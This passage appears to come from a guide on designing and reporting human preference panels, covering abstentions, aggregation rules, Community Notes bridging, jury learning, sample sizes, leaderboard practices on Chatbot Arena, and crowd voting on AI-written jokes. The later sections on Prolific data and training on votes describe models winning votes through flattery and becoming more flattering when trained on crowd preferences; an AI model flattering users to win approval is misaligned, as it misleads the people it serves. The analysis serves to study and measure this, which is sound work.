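|---|---|---|---|
| 50 left-leaning | 27 | 18 | 5 |
| 50 right-leaning | 6 | 14 | 30 |

If the designer drops the abstentions and counts the rest, A wins by 33 votes to 32. If the designer averages A's share of the votes cast in each group, B wins, because A has 27 of 45 votes on the left (60%) and 6 of 20 on the right (30%), an average of 45%. If a joke needs a majority of all 100 raters, neither wins.

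The arithmetic is correct each time, but the three rules measure different things. Dropping abstentions weights each group by how many of its members voted, so the left gets 45 of the 65 votes, or 69%, on a panel that the designer had balanced. Averaging the groups' shares restores the balance by assuming that people who abstained would have voted like the rest of their group. On the right, this is equivalent to counting the 30 abstentions as 9 votes for A and 21 for B. The majority rule counts every abstention as support for neither joke.

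The averaging rule depends heavily on its assumption. Suppose the five left-leaning abstainers would have split three to two for A, like the rest of their group. A would then win a majority of the 100 if at least 15 of the 30 right-leaning abstainers preferred it. Those 30 would then favour A more than the right-leaning people who voted, which is possible if they abstained to avoid being seen laughing at their own side. Without any assumption about how the abstainers would have voted, A's support could be anywhere from 33% to 68%.

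The margins are also too small to show whether A or B won. A leads by only one vote, and the averaged 45% has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is compatible with an even split. The clearest result is that 60% of raters on the right abstained, compared with 10% on the left, a gap of 50 points with a standard error of about 8. All three rules leave this out. A company choosing a joke for a national audience should find out the reason for this gap before trying to settle whether A or B won.

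### Abstention that depends on identity or opinion

If people skip items at random, the panel loses some votes, but the rest are still a fair sample. If one group abstains more than another, but the abstainers in each group have the same tastes as its voters, the totals are biased and reweighting by group corrects them.

Reweighting fails when people abstain because of what they think. Suppose half of a group prefers joke A and half prefers joke B. Everyone who prefers A says so, but half of those who prefer B abstain because A mocks a powerful man and they don't want to seem to defend him. A then gets two thirds of the votes. Weighting this group up or down won't recover the missing opinions, because the bias is within the group. Recruiting more people from the group won't help either, since they would abstain in the same way.

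Votes alone can't show which of these situations applies, so the designer has to ask abstainers why they didn't vote. If right-leaning raters in the example say that both jokes were unfair to their side, their abstentions are a finding about the jokes, and the designer should not replace them with assumed votes for B. If they say they had never heard of the senator in the joke, adding a sentence of background and running a second round may produce real votes. Asking a few randomly chosen abstainers which joke they would pick if they had to also gives a rough check on whether abstainers and voters agree, although a forced choice from someone with no preference is mostly noise.

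Asking a different question can reduce the problem. A rater who won't say which of two cruel jokes is funnier may be willing to say that both offended her, so questions about offence should go to everyone, including those who abstained from the comparison.

### What to record and report

A workable form has two parts. The first asks which joke the rater found funnier, with the options "A", "B", "equally funny" and "I'd rather not choose". Raters who choose the last option are asked why, with reasons such as "I didn't get one of them", "I don't know enough about this person" and "I don't want to judge these". The second part asks whether each joke was funny at all, so a rater can report that both were bad and still say which she preferred. The software should record skipped pages and timeouts separately from "I'd rather not choose", because the rater didn't select that option.

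Some raters will use an "I'd rather not choose" button to save effort. Breaking down each rater's abstention rate by reason and time spent will usually reveal this. A rater who abstains after two seconds on every pair is probably saving effort, unlike one who abstains only on jokes about her religion.

The designer should choose the counting rule before seeing any votes, because different rules could turn the example panel's votes into whichever verdict the designer preferred. A discarded vote should also be removed from the total. In *Crowd Score*, discarded votes stayed in the total and so acted as votes against a joke. Published results should state how many votes each percentage is based on. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) let most of their model judges answer "cannot assess" and left those cases out of the calculations. They warn that different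 tables therefore cover different sets of items. A judge that abstains on all the hard cases can look more accurate than one that attempts them.

A fair summary of the example panel would include the six counts in the table, the reasons for the 35 abstentions, the verdict under the rule chosen in advance, and the fact that the verdict changes under the other two rules. A reader who saw only "A beat B, 33 to 32" could not tell that most of the right-leaning raters had declined to choose.

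## Combining the votes and deciding how many are needed

Suppose that raters from two groups, X and Y, say whether they find each of two jokes funny. Joke P pleases 80% of X and 40% of Y, and joke Q pleases 57% of X and 55% of Y. The panel has 70 raters from X and 30 from Y, but X makes up only 30% of the population. Four common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Joke P | Joke Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
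| Pool all the votes | 68% | 56% | P |
| Give each group equal weight | 60% | 56% | P |
| Post-stratify to the population | 52% | 56% | Q |
| Take the lowest group score | 40% | 55% | Q |

### What each rule is good for

Pooling suits a panel whose mix of raters matches the audience. Here it gives P a 12-point lead, largely because the designer recruited many people from X. If a share x of the raters come from X, P scores 40 + 40x and Q scores 55 + 2x, so P wins only when x is above 39%.

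Equal weighting stops the result from depending on how many raters happened to be recruited from each group. It suits an evaluator who thinks the groups matter equally whatever their size, as when a best man's speech has to work for both families. Post-stratification is the rule for predicting how the public will react. More of this population would enjoy Q, even though P has the higher average across the two groups.

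Taking the lowest group score makes sense when the goal is to find something that no group largely dislikes. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) applied this rule in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who proposed statements and voted on one another's. One side had more participants, but its extra votes could not make up for low support on the other.

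The rule works badly with many small groups, because one of them will probably score low by chance. If ten groups of 20 raters all have a true approval rate of 60%, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 43%. Konya and colleagues had a version of this problem when they divided people by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side, so they added a second method, which Community Notes also uses.

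Using the lowest group score also requires raters to judge each joke separately. If 60% of group X prefer joke P to joke Q and 60% of group Y prefer Q to P, each joke's lowest score is 40%, so the jokes tie.

### How Community Notes finds agreement between opponents

Community Notes is a programme on X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and the platform applies a bridging rule, showing the notes that people with opposing views find helpful. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and Meta have launched similar programmes.

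The algorithm needs no information about raters' politics, because it infers their viewpoints from how they rate. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the version they built at Twitter. It treats a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of the ratings and i_u is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, both on a single line that runs through zero. When they are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. That leaves i_n, the note's intercept, which measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. The procedure has five steps:

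1. Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have made fewer than ten. (Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, a page of the programme's documentation, gives the same minimum for raters.)
2. Fit the model by making the prediction errors small, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint.
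3. Provisionally label a note "helpful" if its intercept is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. Every other note "needs more ratings".
4. Remove raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, and people whose own notes did poorly. This removed about half the raters.
5. Fit the model again and apply the same thresholds.

The unequal penalties in the second step make a one-sided note fail. Suppose everyone who rates a note has a viewpoint of +1 and rates it 0.6 above the sum of μ and their own leniency. The model can attribute the 0.6 to the note's intercept or to its viewpoint. Since the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the split with the lowest total penalty is 0.1 for the intercept and 0.5 for the viewpoint, and the note falls well short of 0.40. If raters at −1 like the note just as much, viewpoint can't explain both sides' ratings.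 Nearly all of the 0.6 then goes to the intercept, and the note passes.

The same model would not necessarily rank joke Q higher. If X is at +1, Y is at −1 and many people from both have rated the jokes, P's ratings fit 0.60 + 0.20f and Q's fit 0.56 + 0.01f, where f is the rater's viewpoint. The intercept depends on the first number, so P still ranks higher, as it does under equal weighting. With μ at 0.5, though, the intercepts would be about 0.10 and 0.06, and neither joke would pass, because passing would take approval from about 90% of raters in the middle. A designer who wants Q to win should use the lowest group score or add a strong enough penalty for appealing more to one side. Konya and colleagues added such a penalty, but their measure still relied mainly on the intercept.

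Twitter's earlier rule required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, notes chosen by the new algorithm scored higher in perceived helpfulness than notes chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Wojcik and colleagues also used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated.

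The model is attractive for jokes because its line of viewpoints need not be political. The line might run from people who like crude jokes to people who like gentle ones, a division that quotas for age and gender would miss. But a single line may be too simple for humour, and the model needs many raters who have judged some of the same jokes. It also treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough jokes to show otherwise, so it makes sense to start everyone on the same varied set.

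The fourth step is risky for jokes, because a rater who disagrees with the provisional labels may just have unusual taste. Goyal and colleagues propose a change that has the same risk. The standard model gives every rater equal influence after accounting for viewpoint, whereas theirs gives more influence to raters whose remaining judgements track the estimated quality of the notes. On heavily rated notes, their model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. This weighting helps when some raters are careless, but on a humour panel it could also discount the votes of someone with a rare sense of humour.

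### Whether bridging rewards blandness

Even if a joke annoys nobody, it may not delight anybody. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that bridging systems built on language models may promote "generic, broadly appealing but insubstantial content", and that some communities need dissent more than mutual understanding.

The evidence on the other side comes from outside humour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites a 2020 internal Facebook study in which comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality than those that attracted a uniform one. But the signs of quality included respectful language and less engagement with bullying, and a respectful comment can still be dull. Konya and colleagues' project is a better counterexample. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the final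 statements, which included joint demands to world leaders during a war. However, the participants were all peacebuilders, so they were more willing than most people to look for agreement.

The objection has some force for jokes, because a faint smile and helpless laughter both count as a yes on a yes-or-no question. Half of X might find P hilarious while nobody finds Q more than mildly amusing, and the scores in the table would be the same. The designer can detect this by asking how funny each joke was and reporting the share of top ratings.

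*Bridging Systems* (2023) treats bridging as a matter of degree. A panel designer can do the same by setting a minimum score that every group must give, instead of trying to make the lowest group score as high as possible. With a minimum of 35%, both jokes qualify and P wins on its average, but with a minimum of 50%, only Q qualifies. The right minimum depends on how much harm it does to alienate a group. A company that can show different jokes to different users has less need to bridge, since it can show P to people in X and find something else for Y.

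Choosing a set of jokes instead of a single winner eases the conflict but doesn't remove it. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) proves that, for one measure of how well a chosen set connects voters, a rule that guarantees a quarter of the best possible connection can guarantee no more than half of the best possible approval. Actual votes may allow much better results than this worst case, so *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) examines when a particular set of ballots allows given levels of both bridging and representation.

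### Juries with assigned seats

All these rules combine the votes of whoever took part. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer state whose votes should count, and then predicts those votes. Its model was trained on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It learned to predict how each person would rate a new comment, using their past ratings as well as details such as gender, race and politics. A persona prompt gives a model only the personal details, without the past ratings.

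The designer then assigns the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The system randomly draws many juries that match this assignment, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median jury's verdict. It also shows what share of the juries disagree with that verdict, and the smallest change to the seats that would reverse it.

That share is useful because juries of twelve vary a good deal. If six jurors come from X and six from Y, only about 68% of juries would give joke P seven or more votes. A designer who convened one real jury couldn't tell whether it was typical.

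Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times as many seats as they would have had on juries that mirrored the original raters, and this changed 14% of the verdicts. The choice of jurors therefore matters, though these results don't show that the moderators chose well. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings.

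Taking the median protects the verdict from large errors in predicting a few jurors' ratings, but not from an error that affects nearly all of them. The share of predicted juries that dissent doesn't account for such an error either, so if 95% of predicted juries call a joke funny, the chance that a real jury would do so may be much lower. Jury learning suits decisions where somebody has to take responsibility for whose view prevails, for example by reserving four of twelve seats for the people a joke is about.

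### How many votes a comparison takes

Some bridging systems set no fixed number of votes. In Meta's version of Community Notes, the number depends on who rates a note and how many people who usually disagree find it helpful, as Meta explained in its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. For an ordinary pairwise comparison, the designer can calculate the number in advance. If a share 0.5 + δ of people prefer one joke, the number of independent votes needed to tell this from an even split is about

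n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²).

For a 5% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance), z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. For a 55% preference, δ is 0.05 and n is 2.8² / 0.01, or 784 votes. A 60% preference takes 196 votes and a 70% preference takes 49, because doubling the margin cuts the number to a quarter. These totals exclude ties.

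Votes from the same person are seldom independent, since someone who likes one system's dry humour will keep voting for it. If each rater casts m votes and any two of them have a correlation of r, the designer has to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1)r.

With ten votes per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the panel needs about 1,490 votes instead of 784. These come from 149 people rather than 784, so asking each person for ten votes is still cheaper if recruitment is the main cost. At this correlation, one person's votes are never worth more than ten independent ones, no matter how many that person casts, so the designer needs at least 79 raters.

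Votes on the same pair of jokes are also correlated when the aim is to compare two joke-writing systems rather than two jokes. General readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.08 on the quality of prompted text. If 20 people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.08, the multiplier is 2.52 and the total is about 1,980 votes, spread over 99 pairs. Collecting 784 votes on a single pair would provide a lot of information about those two jokes but very little about the systems.

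Comparing groups takes more people. Detecting a 10-point gap between two groups, such as 55% against 45%, requires about 392 independent raters in each, again with 5% significance and 80% power. Using the lowest group score also takes many raters. Showing that joke Q pleases more than half of each group takes about 400 raters from X, where its true score is 57%, and 784 from Y, where it is 55%. Even then, the chance that both tests succeed is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

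### What Lee found in real comparisons

Lee applied the same formula to Chatbot Arena with 90% power, which raises the number of votes needed to detect a 55% preference to 1,051. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner, the stronger model's median share of those votes was 82%, which 26 votes would have been enough to detect. But in 6 of the 34 pairs, the stronger model got 60% or less. Its median share in those six was 57.2%, which takes about 506 votes to detect. Results this close were about as common for AI-generated images (14% of comparisons) and much more common for computer code (41%), but Lee didn't study humour.

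Directing votes towards the most revealing questions can settle a close comparison only if a few types of question account for most of the difference. Lee recommends fixed sets of test questions when the budget is small, because people's preferences varied less from question to question on one such set, MT-Bench, than on Chatbot Arena. But the median margin in the study was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Chatbot Arena (32.1), so using a fixed set doesn't guarantee an easier comparison.

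Lee also found that correlation between votes on the same question hardly mattered. That result doesn't apply to most panels, because nearly every vote between two models on Chatbot Arena was about a different question, while panellists usually judge the same items.

Lee suggests planning the study with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. If 28 of 50 raters prefer A, the estimate is 56%, and the full study would need about 731 votes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the study could need fewer than 70 votes, or B could be the favourite. A pilot this small can reveal a very large difference, but the designer should base the final number of votes on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

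If the study then finds no significant difference, Lee advises calling it underpowered instead of concluding that the models are equally good. A claim of equality needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within a range where any difference is too small to matter, such as 45% to 55%.

### Panels of five or ten

Five raters can't produce a significant result on a single pair of jokes. If nobody has a preference, all five will choose the same joke 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Ten raters have to split at least nine to one for the result to be significant. If 80% of the public prefer joke A, a random panel of ten will produce such a split only 38% of the time. If 55% prefer it, the panel will favour A about half the time, tie 23% of the time and favour B the rest.

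Many votes from a small panel provide less information than the same number of independent votes, because each rater's votes are correlated. If five raters each compare 200 pairs of outputs from two systems, they cast 1,000 votes. With a within-rater correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to about 48 independent votes, enough to detect a preference of roughly 70%. Ten raters who judge 100 pairs each also cast 1,000 votes, but these are equivalent to 92 independent votes and can detect a preference of about 65%.

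Small panels also provide weak evidence that a joke is harmless. If it offends one person in ten, there is a 35% chance that nobody on a panel of ten will be offended.

Small panels can still find faults, confirm large differences and apply a written standard that the raters agree on. If the five raters are the editors who decide what a magazine prints, their vote needs no significance test, because they aren't a sample of a larger group.

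### What a published verdict should disclose

*Are We Benchmarking the Wrong Thing?*, a discussion of a humour leaderboard on the AI platform Hugging Face, includes a checklist of what readers need to know. Together with Loakman and colleagues' evaluation statement and the calculations above, it suggests that a published verdict should disclose:

- what the result means and what readers shouldn't infer from it, for example that raters preferred A's jokes in this set, not that A is funnier in general
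- the exact question, and whether raters knew or could guess who wrote each output
- where the outputs came from, how many there were and how the designer varied their order
- who the raters were, how the designer recruited and paid them, and how many came from each group
- the model version, full prompt and settings for any simulated raters, and how well their votes matched those of real people
- the number of raters, votes per rater and votes per output, since 1,000 votes from five people are not 1,000 opinions
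- the number of ties, abstentions and discarded votes in each group, with reasons for the abstentions
- the rule for combining votes, any population figures behind the weights, whether the designer chose the rule before seeing the votes, and whether another reasonable rule would change the winner
- the full split of votes for each group, because 51% to 49% and 98% to 2% produce the same winner
- a margin of error that allows for repeated raters and outputs, and the smallest difference the panel could reliably have detected
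- how certain any ranking is (as Petrova and colleagues do in giving their top model a 95.6% probability of being the best of 28, while noting that many lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable)
- the date, any changes to the question or the panel since the last round, and the anonymised votes if the raters have agreed to their release

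## What crowd votes fail to show

The New Yorker's caption contest collected more than 250 million votes in eight years, according to Zhang and colleagues, all from people who chose to rate its cartoons. If the public is evenly split between a dry caption and a silly one, but people who prefer the dry one are 50% more likely to vote, the dry caption will get 60% of the votes, however many are collected.

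### An open vote on joke-writing programs

SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, held its first joke-writing contest in 2026. According to the contest's website, *MWAHAHA* (SemEval, 2025), programs had to write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese that contained two rarely paired words or related to a news headline. In a separate task, they captioned GIFs (short animated images). Anybody on the internet could vote by choosing the funnier of two programs' answers to the same prompt. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams entered.

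Voting on the final entries lasted less than three weeks. In *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, Chiruzzo (2026) told the teams that entrants couldn't vote. He also said the leaderboard would stay hidden for the time being because the organisers might hire extra raters, which could cause a sudden surge of votes. According to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, they did hire some through Prolific, and they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. They calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random many times and seeing how much the ratings change.

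The number of votes differed between programs, partly because the pairing was random and skipped votes didn't count. The rating intervals give a rough idea of how much information the votes provided. In English, the program lmfaoooo scored 1041, with an interval from 1009 to 1064. That width implies a standard error of about 14 points, or 0.081 in Bradley–Terry strength on the usual scale. With n independent votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error would be 2/√n, so the program's rating is about as precise as one based on 600 such votes.

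That was not enough to find a single winner. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, say their program ranked first in English and Chinese, but it shared first place in both languages with the organisers' entry, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts. That entry tied for first in every task. Most of the elaborate programs with higher ratings were only slightly ahead of it, with overlapping intervals. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), a discussion thread, an organiser told another team that it was first "along with 8 other systems".

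A shared first place doesn't show that nine programs are equally funny, and the ranks themselves can mislead. A program's rank depended on how many others had intervals entirely above its own, so a wider interval could improve its rank. In the trial round, reported in *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), an English program rated 1021 (interval 991 to 1050) came fourth, while one rated 1020 (interval 973 to 1063) shared second place.

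Narrow intervals don't show that the right people voted, either. Ajayi and Mitra had one language model judge jokes written by nine models for the same contest's prompts. The judge's 10,800 verdicts showed a significant difference between the two models in 32 of the 36 pairs, although no human audience took part.

Tikhonov and Ivanov found that one crowd's votes can be poor predictors of another's. They had a language model compare jokes on 17 features, such as dark humour and wordplay, and trained a simple statistical model to predict votes from the comparisons. After training on Reddit votes, the statistical model predicted other Reddit votes correctly 83% of the time, but its accuracy was only 52% for paid workers and 51% for visitors to Humor Arena, a joke-voting website. After training on the paid workers' votes, its accuracy was 72% on Reddit and 66% on Humor Arena. Each crowd rated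 different jokes, so differences in taste may not fully explain these results.

A designer who has to use an open vote can check for self-selection by having a recruited sample judge some of the same pairs. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the open vote partly reflects who chose to vote. The contest's organisers could make this comparison because they had both volunteers and paid raters. A burst of new voters who nearly all support one program is another warning sign, because the program's makers may have asked their friends to vote.

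### Picking the best of many entries

In the contest's trial round, the organisers kept only each participant's highest-rated submission, so a participant with five submissions had five chances of a lucky score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, after analysing data from two million of its votes. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete there.

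Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. To show that luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

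LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that keeps only its highest score is selecting for favourable noise.

The size of the advantage is also disputed. In the summary of their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in their main text they report about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

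Each identical copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of 27 such scores would be too high by about 22 points on average. If the model then received as many fresh votes as it had before, that overestimate would halve. Luck alone is unlikely to add 100 points. A bigger gain requires versions that really differ, like two other Cohere models that scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model, but "best" here means the model that Arena's voters like most.

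LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can use it. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena has promised to mark the published score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes come in. The fresh votes address scores inflated by luck, but the rejected versions' scores remain unpublished. In response to an earlier LMArena statement, the software developer Simon Willison argued that hiding those scores deprives people of useful information about how well companies are doing.

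A designer can detect this kind of luck by choosing the best version with one set of votes and scoring it with another. If the score is noticeably lower on the second set, part of the first score was luck. The designer should also publish the number of versions tested.

A company can also train its models to suit the crowd. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much Arena's human voters would have favoured the trained model. It is still worth testing systems with new questions and new raters, because a system that improves only on the crowd's leaderboard has probably adapted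 to that crowd.

Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It thinks users vote for answers that look impressive over correct ones. But Surge sells data from its own raters, so it benefits if people distrust open crowds, and its judgements aren't necessarily better than the voters'.

### The case for the crowd

Crowd votes look better in Prolific's HUMAINE data. By June 2026, it included 50,769 votes for a winner in comparisons of 51 models. Prolific recruits its voters, so self-selection should be less of a problem than on an open website.

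To find out what the voters rewarded, Prolific had a language model score the conversations on qualities such as whether the answers achieved the user's goal and how wordy or flattering they were. Prolific then counted a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins (95% confidence interval: 2.39 to 2.60).

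This doesn't mean substance decided five votes out of seven, because an effective answer that was also flattering could win without counting as a taste win or a cheap win. Prolific reports that surface qualities decided 6.6% of votes in mid-2025 and that taste wins were about 10 percentage points more common than cheap wins. If the 6.6% refers to cheap wins, taste wins made up about 17% of votes, and roughly three quarters were neither.

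Prolific also calculated how an answer's odds of winning changed when its lead in a given quality grew by one standard deviation. The second column of figures adjusts for some models being better than others overall.

| Quality in which the answer leads | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
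| Wordiness | 0.94 | 0.96 |

By these figures, crowds do not simply vote for the longer answer, contrary to common belief. Prolific also ranked the models with the effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence removed. This ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary one, so those qualities had hardly affected which models ranked higher.

Flattery did help individual answers. The pooled odds ratio of 1.33 turns an even chance of winning into 57%. Allowing for model strength lowers the ratio to 1.12, which gives a 53% chance and removes about 60% of the effect on the logarithmic scale that Bradley–Terry uses. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models happening to be more flattering, but that would make the pooled figure too low, because flattering answers would often lose for other reasons. A more likely explanation is that some models that win often also flatter more,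 or that the flattery scores partly measure something else people like, such as warmth.

All these results depend on the language model's scores. If those scores reflect the same mistakes about effectiveness as the crowd's votes, the crowd will appear to have better taste than it does. A designer can check by asking people who haven't seen the votes to score a sample of answers for flattery and effectiveness. Some of Prolific's other results are less favourable to the crowd. Answers whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). Models that reason at length before answering got high marks for helpfulness and completeness, yet ranked in the bottom half.

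### How training magnifies a small bias

A leaderboard only counts crowd votes, but a developer can also use them to train a model to write answers that win votes. Even a slight preference for flattery among voters has a much larger effect in training, because training keeps moving the model towards whatever scores well.

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one that voters would be most likely to choose. Assume that only effectiveness and flattery matter, that they vary independently, and that they affect votes as much as the table's last column shows. On average, the chosen answer will be about 2.9 standard deviations more effective than a typical one and about 1.4 more flattering. It will be more flattering than about 91% of the original answers, even though flattery changed an evenly matched vote only from 50% to 53%. With the pooled figures, the chosen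 answer would be 1.9 standard deviations more flattering.

The chosen answer is also much more effective, so training on votes isn't necessarily a mistake. But it makes models more flattering too, and a leaderboard may not show this, because the rankings stay the same if every model becomes equally flattering.

So far, newer models in Prolific's data have been no more flattering than older ones (correlation about 0.01). But surface qualities decided close to 9% of votes in 2026, up from 6.6%. Prolific's explanation is that flattery and length decide more votes as models become more alike in substance.

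A designer can check whether models are becoming more flattering by scoring old and new models' answers to the same questions for flattery, separately from which answers win. If the scores rise while the rankings stay the same, the models are becoming more flattering together. Anyone who trains on the votes should estimate the effect of flattery on them, controlling for model strength, and try to remove it from the training signal.

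### What an average hides

If joke A gets 50% of 10,000 votes against joke B, the same total can mean that voters see little difference between them or that half love A and half love B. Earlier examples of averages that hid a split include models that ranked differently in the US and the UK, and AI-written fiction that general readers preferred but trained readers rejected.

Prolific also found large differences between styles of judging. In the pairs of models that people compared most often, a model's share of the vote differed by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on whether voters preferred the winner on nearly everything, on a few qualities or despite a drawback. These differences are partly circular, because Prolific worked out each person's style from the same ratings that showed which model won. A model that wins on friendliness, for example, will do well among votes where friendliness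 decided the result. The size of the differences therefore doesn't establish that judging style matters more than age or country.

A leaderboard also counts a vote as one win regardless of how much the voter liked the winner. When voters favoured the winner on nearly every quality, they rated their willingness to use it again at 4.52 out of 5 on average. When they chose it despite preferring its rival on at least one quality, the average was 4.27.

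Averages are especially risky for humour. *Memes-as-Replies* (2026) collected 500,000 votes from 2,325 crowd workers on whether a panel from a Japanese comic was a funny reply to a message. Five people judged each reply, and their agreement, measured with a multi-rater version of kappa, was −0.022, slightly worse than chance.

The paper reports that many of the replies still got consistent judgements. But with 100,000 replies and five votes each, about 6,250 would get a unanimous verdict even if every voter tossed a coin. Before treating the unanimous replies as reliably funny or unfunny, a designer should show them to five new people. If the new people are as divided about these replies as about the rest, the first five agreed by chance.

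When votes on a pair of jokes split evenly, the designer can check whether the same people vote together again on a similar pair. For example, each pair might contain a pun and a dark joke. If voters have no real preference, their first choice won't predict their second, and about half will pick the same kind of joke twice. If the crowd consists of two equal camps that each choose their favourite kind 90% of the time, 82% will pick the same kind twice (0.9² + 0.1²). The designer doesn't need to know anybody's age or politics, but each person has to judge several pairs.

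Asking voters how funny each joke was also helps, because it separates two mildly funny jokes from two that half the voters love and half hate. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues organised an earlier SemEval contest, listed on Meaney's author page, in which programs had to predict whether people's ratings of a text would vary widely. Predicting this proved harder than telling whether the text was humorous, so designers can't rely on software to find the divisive jokes.

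### Why predictions stop at 66%

Prolific tried to predict which answer each person would choose. Its programs used the conversation's length and structure, measures of hedging and flattery, and the language model's quality scores. The programs were right about 66% of the time, and adjusting them changed this by no more than half a percentage point. They did equally well on people whose votes were not in the training data, so they hadn't simply memorised individual voters.

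Three further attempts failed to improve on this. Having a language model read both answers and pick a winner changed the accuracy by about a point, even when the model could see the voter's past reasoning. Sorting voters into hidden groups with different tastes didn't help. In the third attempt, a language model examined votes whose results it knew and suggested reasons for them, such as that the winning answer named its sources. The predictions got 1.4 points worse when Prolific scored answers on those qualities without revealing which answer had won, so the explanations had sounded convincing only because the model already knew the result.

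Prolific's methods couldn't predict the remaining 34%, but this doesn't show that it is noise, as Prolific also points out. The predictions were more accurate when one answer was clearly better, and many of the mistakes came when the answers were close. In close comparisons, a vote may depend on whether the advice suited the person's circumstances or whether the answer made a firm recommendation, and the scores may have missed these qualities.

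Prolific sees some support for the limit in another analysis, where one underlying factor, a general liking for one model, explained 65% of the variation in people's answers to the five rating questions. Prolific thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence, but the two percentages measure different things, so a factor that explains 65% of the variation doesn't limit predictions to 65% accuracy. Random guessing, for example, explains none of the variation and is still right half the time.

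A test–retest study, in which the same people judge the same pairs twice, can test whether noise alone causes the limit, and Prolific plans to run one. If it does, nobody could predict more than 66% of choices correctly, even with full knowledge of the person and both answers, and people would repeat between 55% and 66% of their choices. The lower figure applies if every choice has a 66% chance of going one way (0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55). The higher one applies if people are certain about 32% of the pairs and choose at random for the rest (0.32 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.66).

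If people repeated 90% of their choices, a perfect predictor could be right 90% to 95% of the time, and Prolific's programs would fall well short of that. The study would need a long enough gap for people to forget their first choices, since remembering them would make their choices look more stable than they are. People would also have to reread the original conversations, because a new chat would produce different AI responses to judge.

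Even if voters repeated their choices, it would be unclear whether the missing information concerns the answers or the person. Each HUMAINE voter judged replies to their own messages, so the data can't show how often two people agree about the same pair. Prolific could also ask other people to judge the conversations. If they mostly agreed with the original voters, the programs would be missing a quality that people generally recognise. If only the original voters repeated their choices, the reason could be personal taste, or something about their situation that a stranger reading the conversation wouldn't know.
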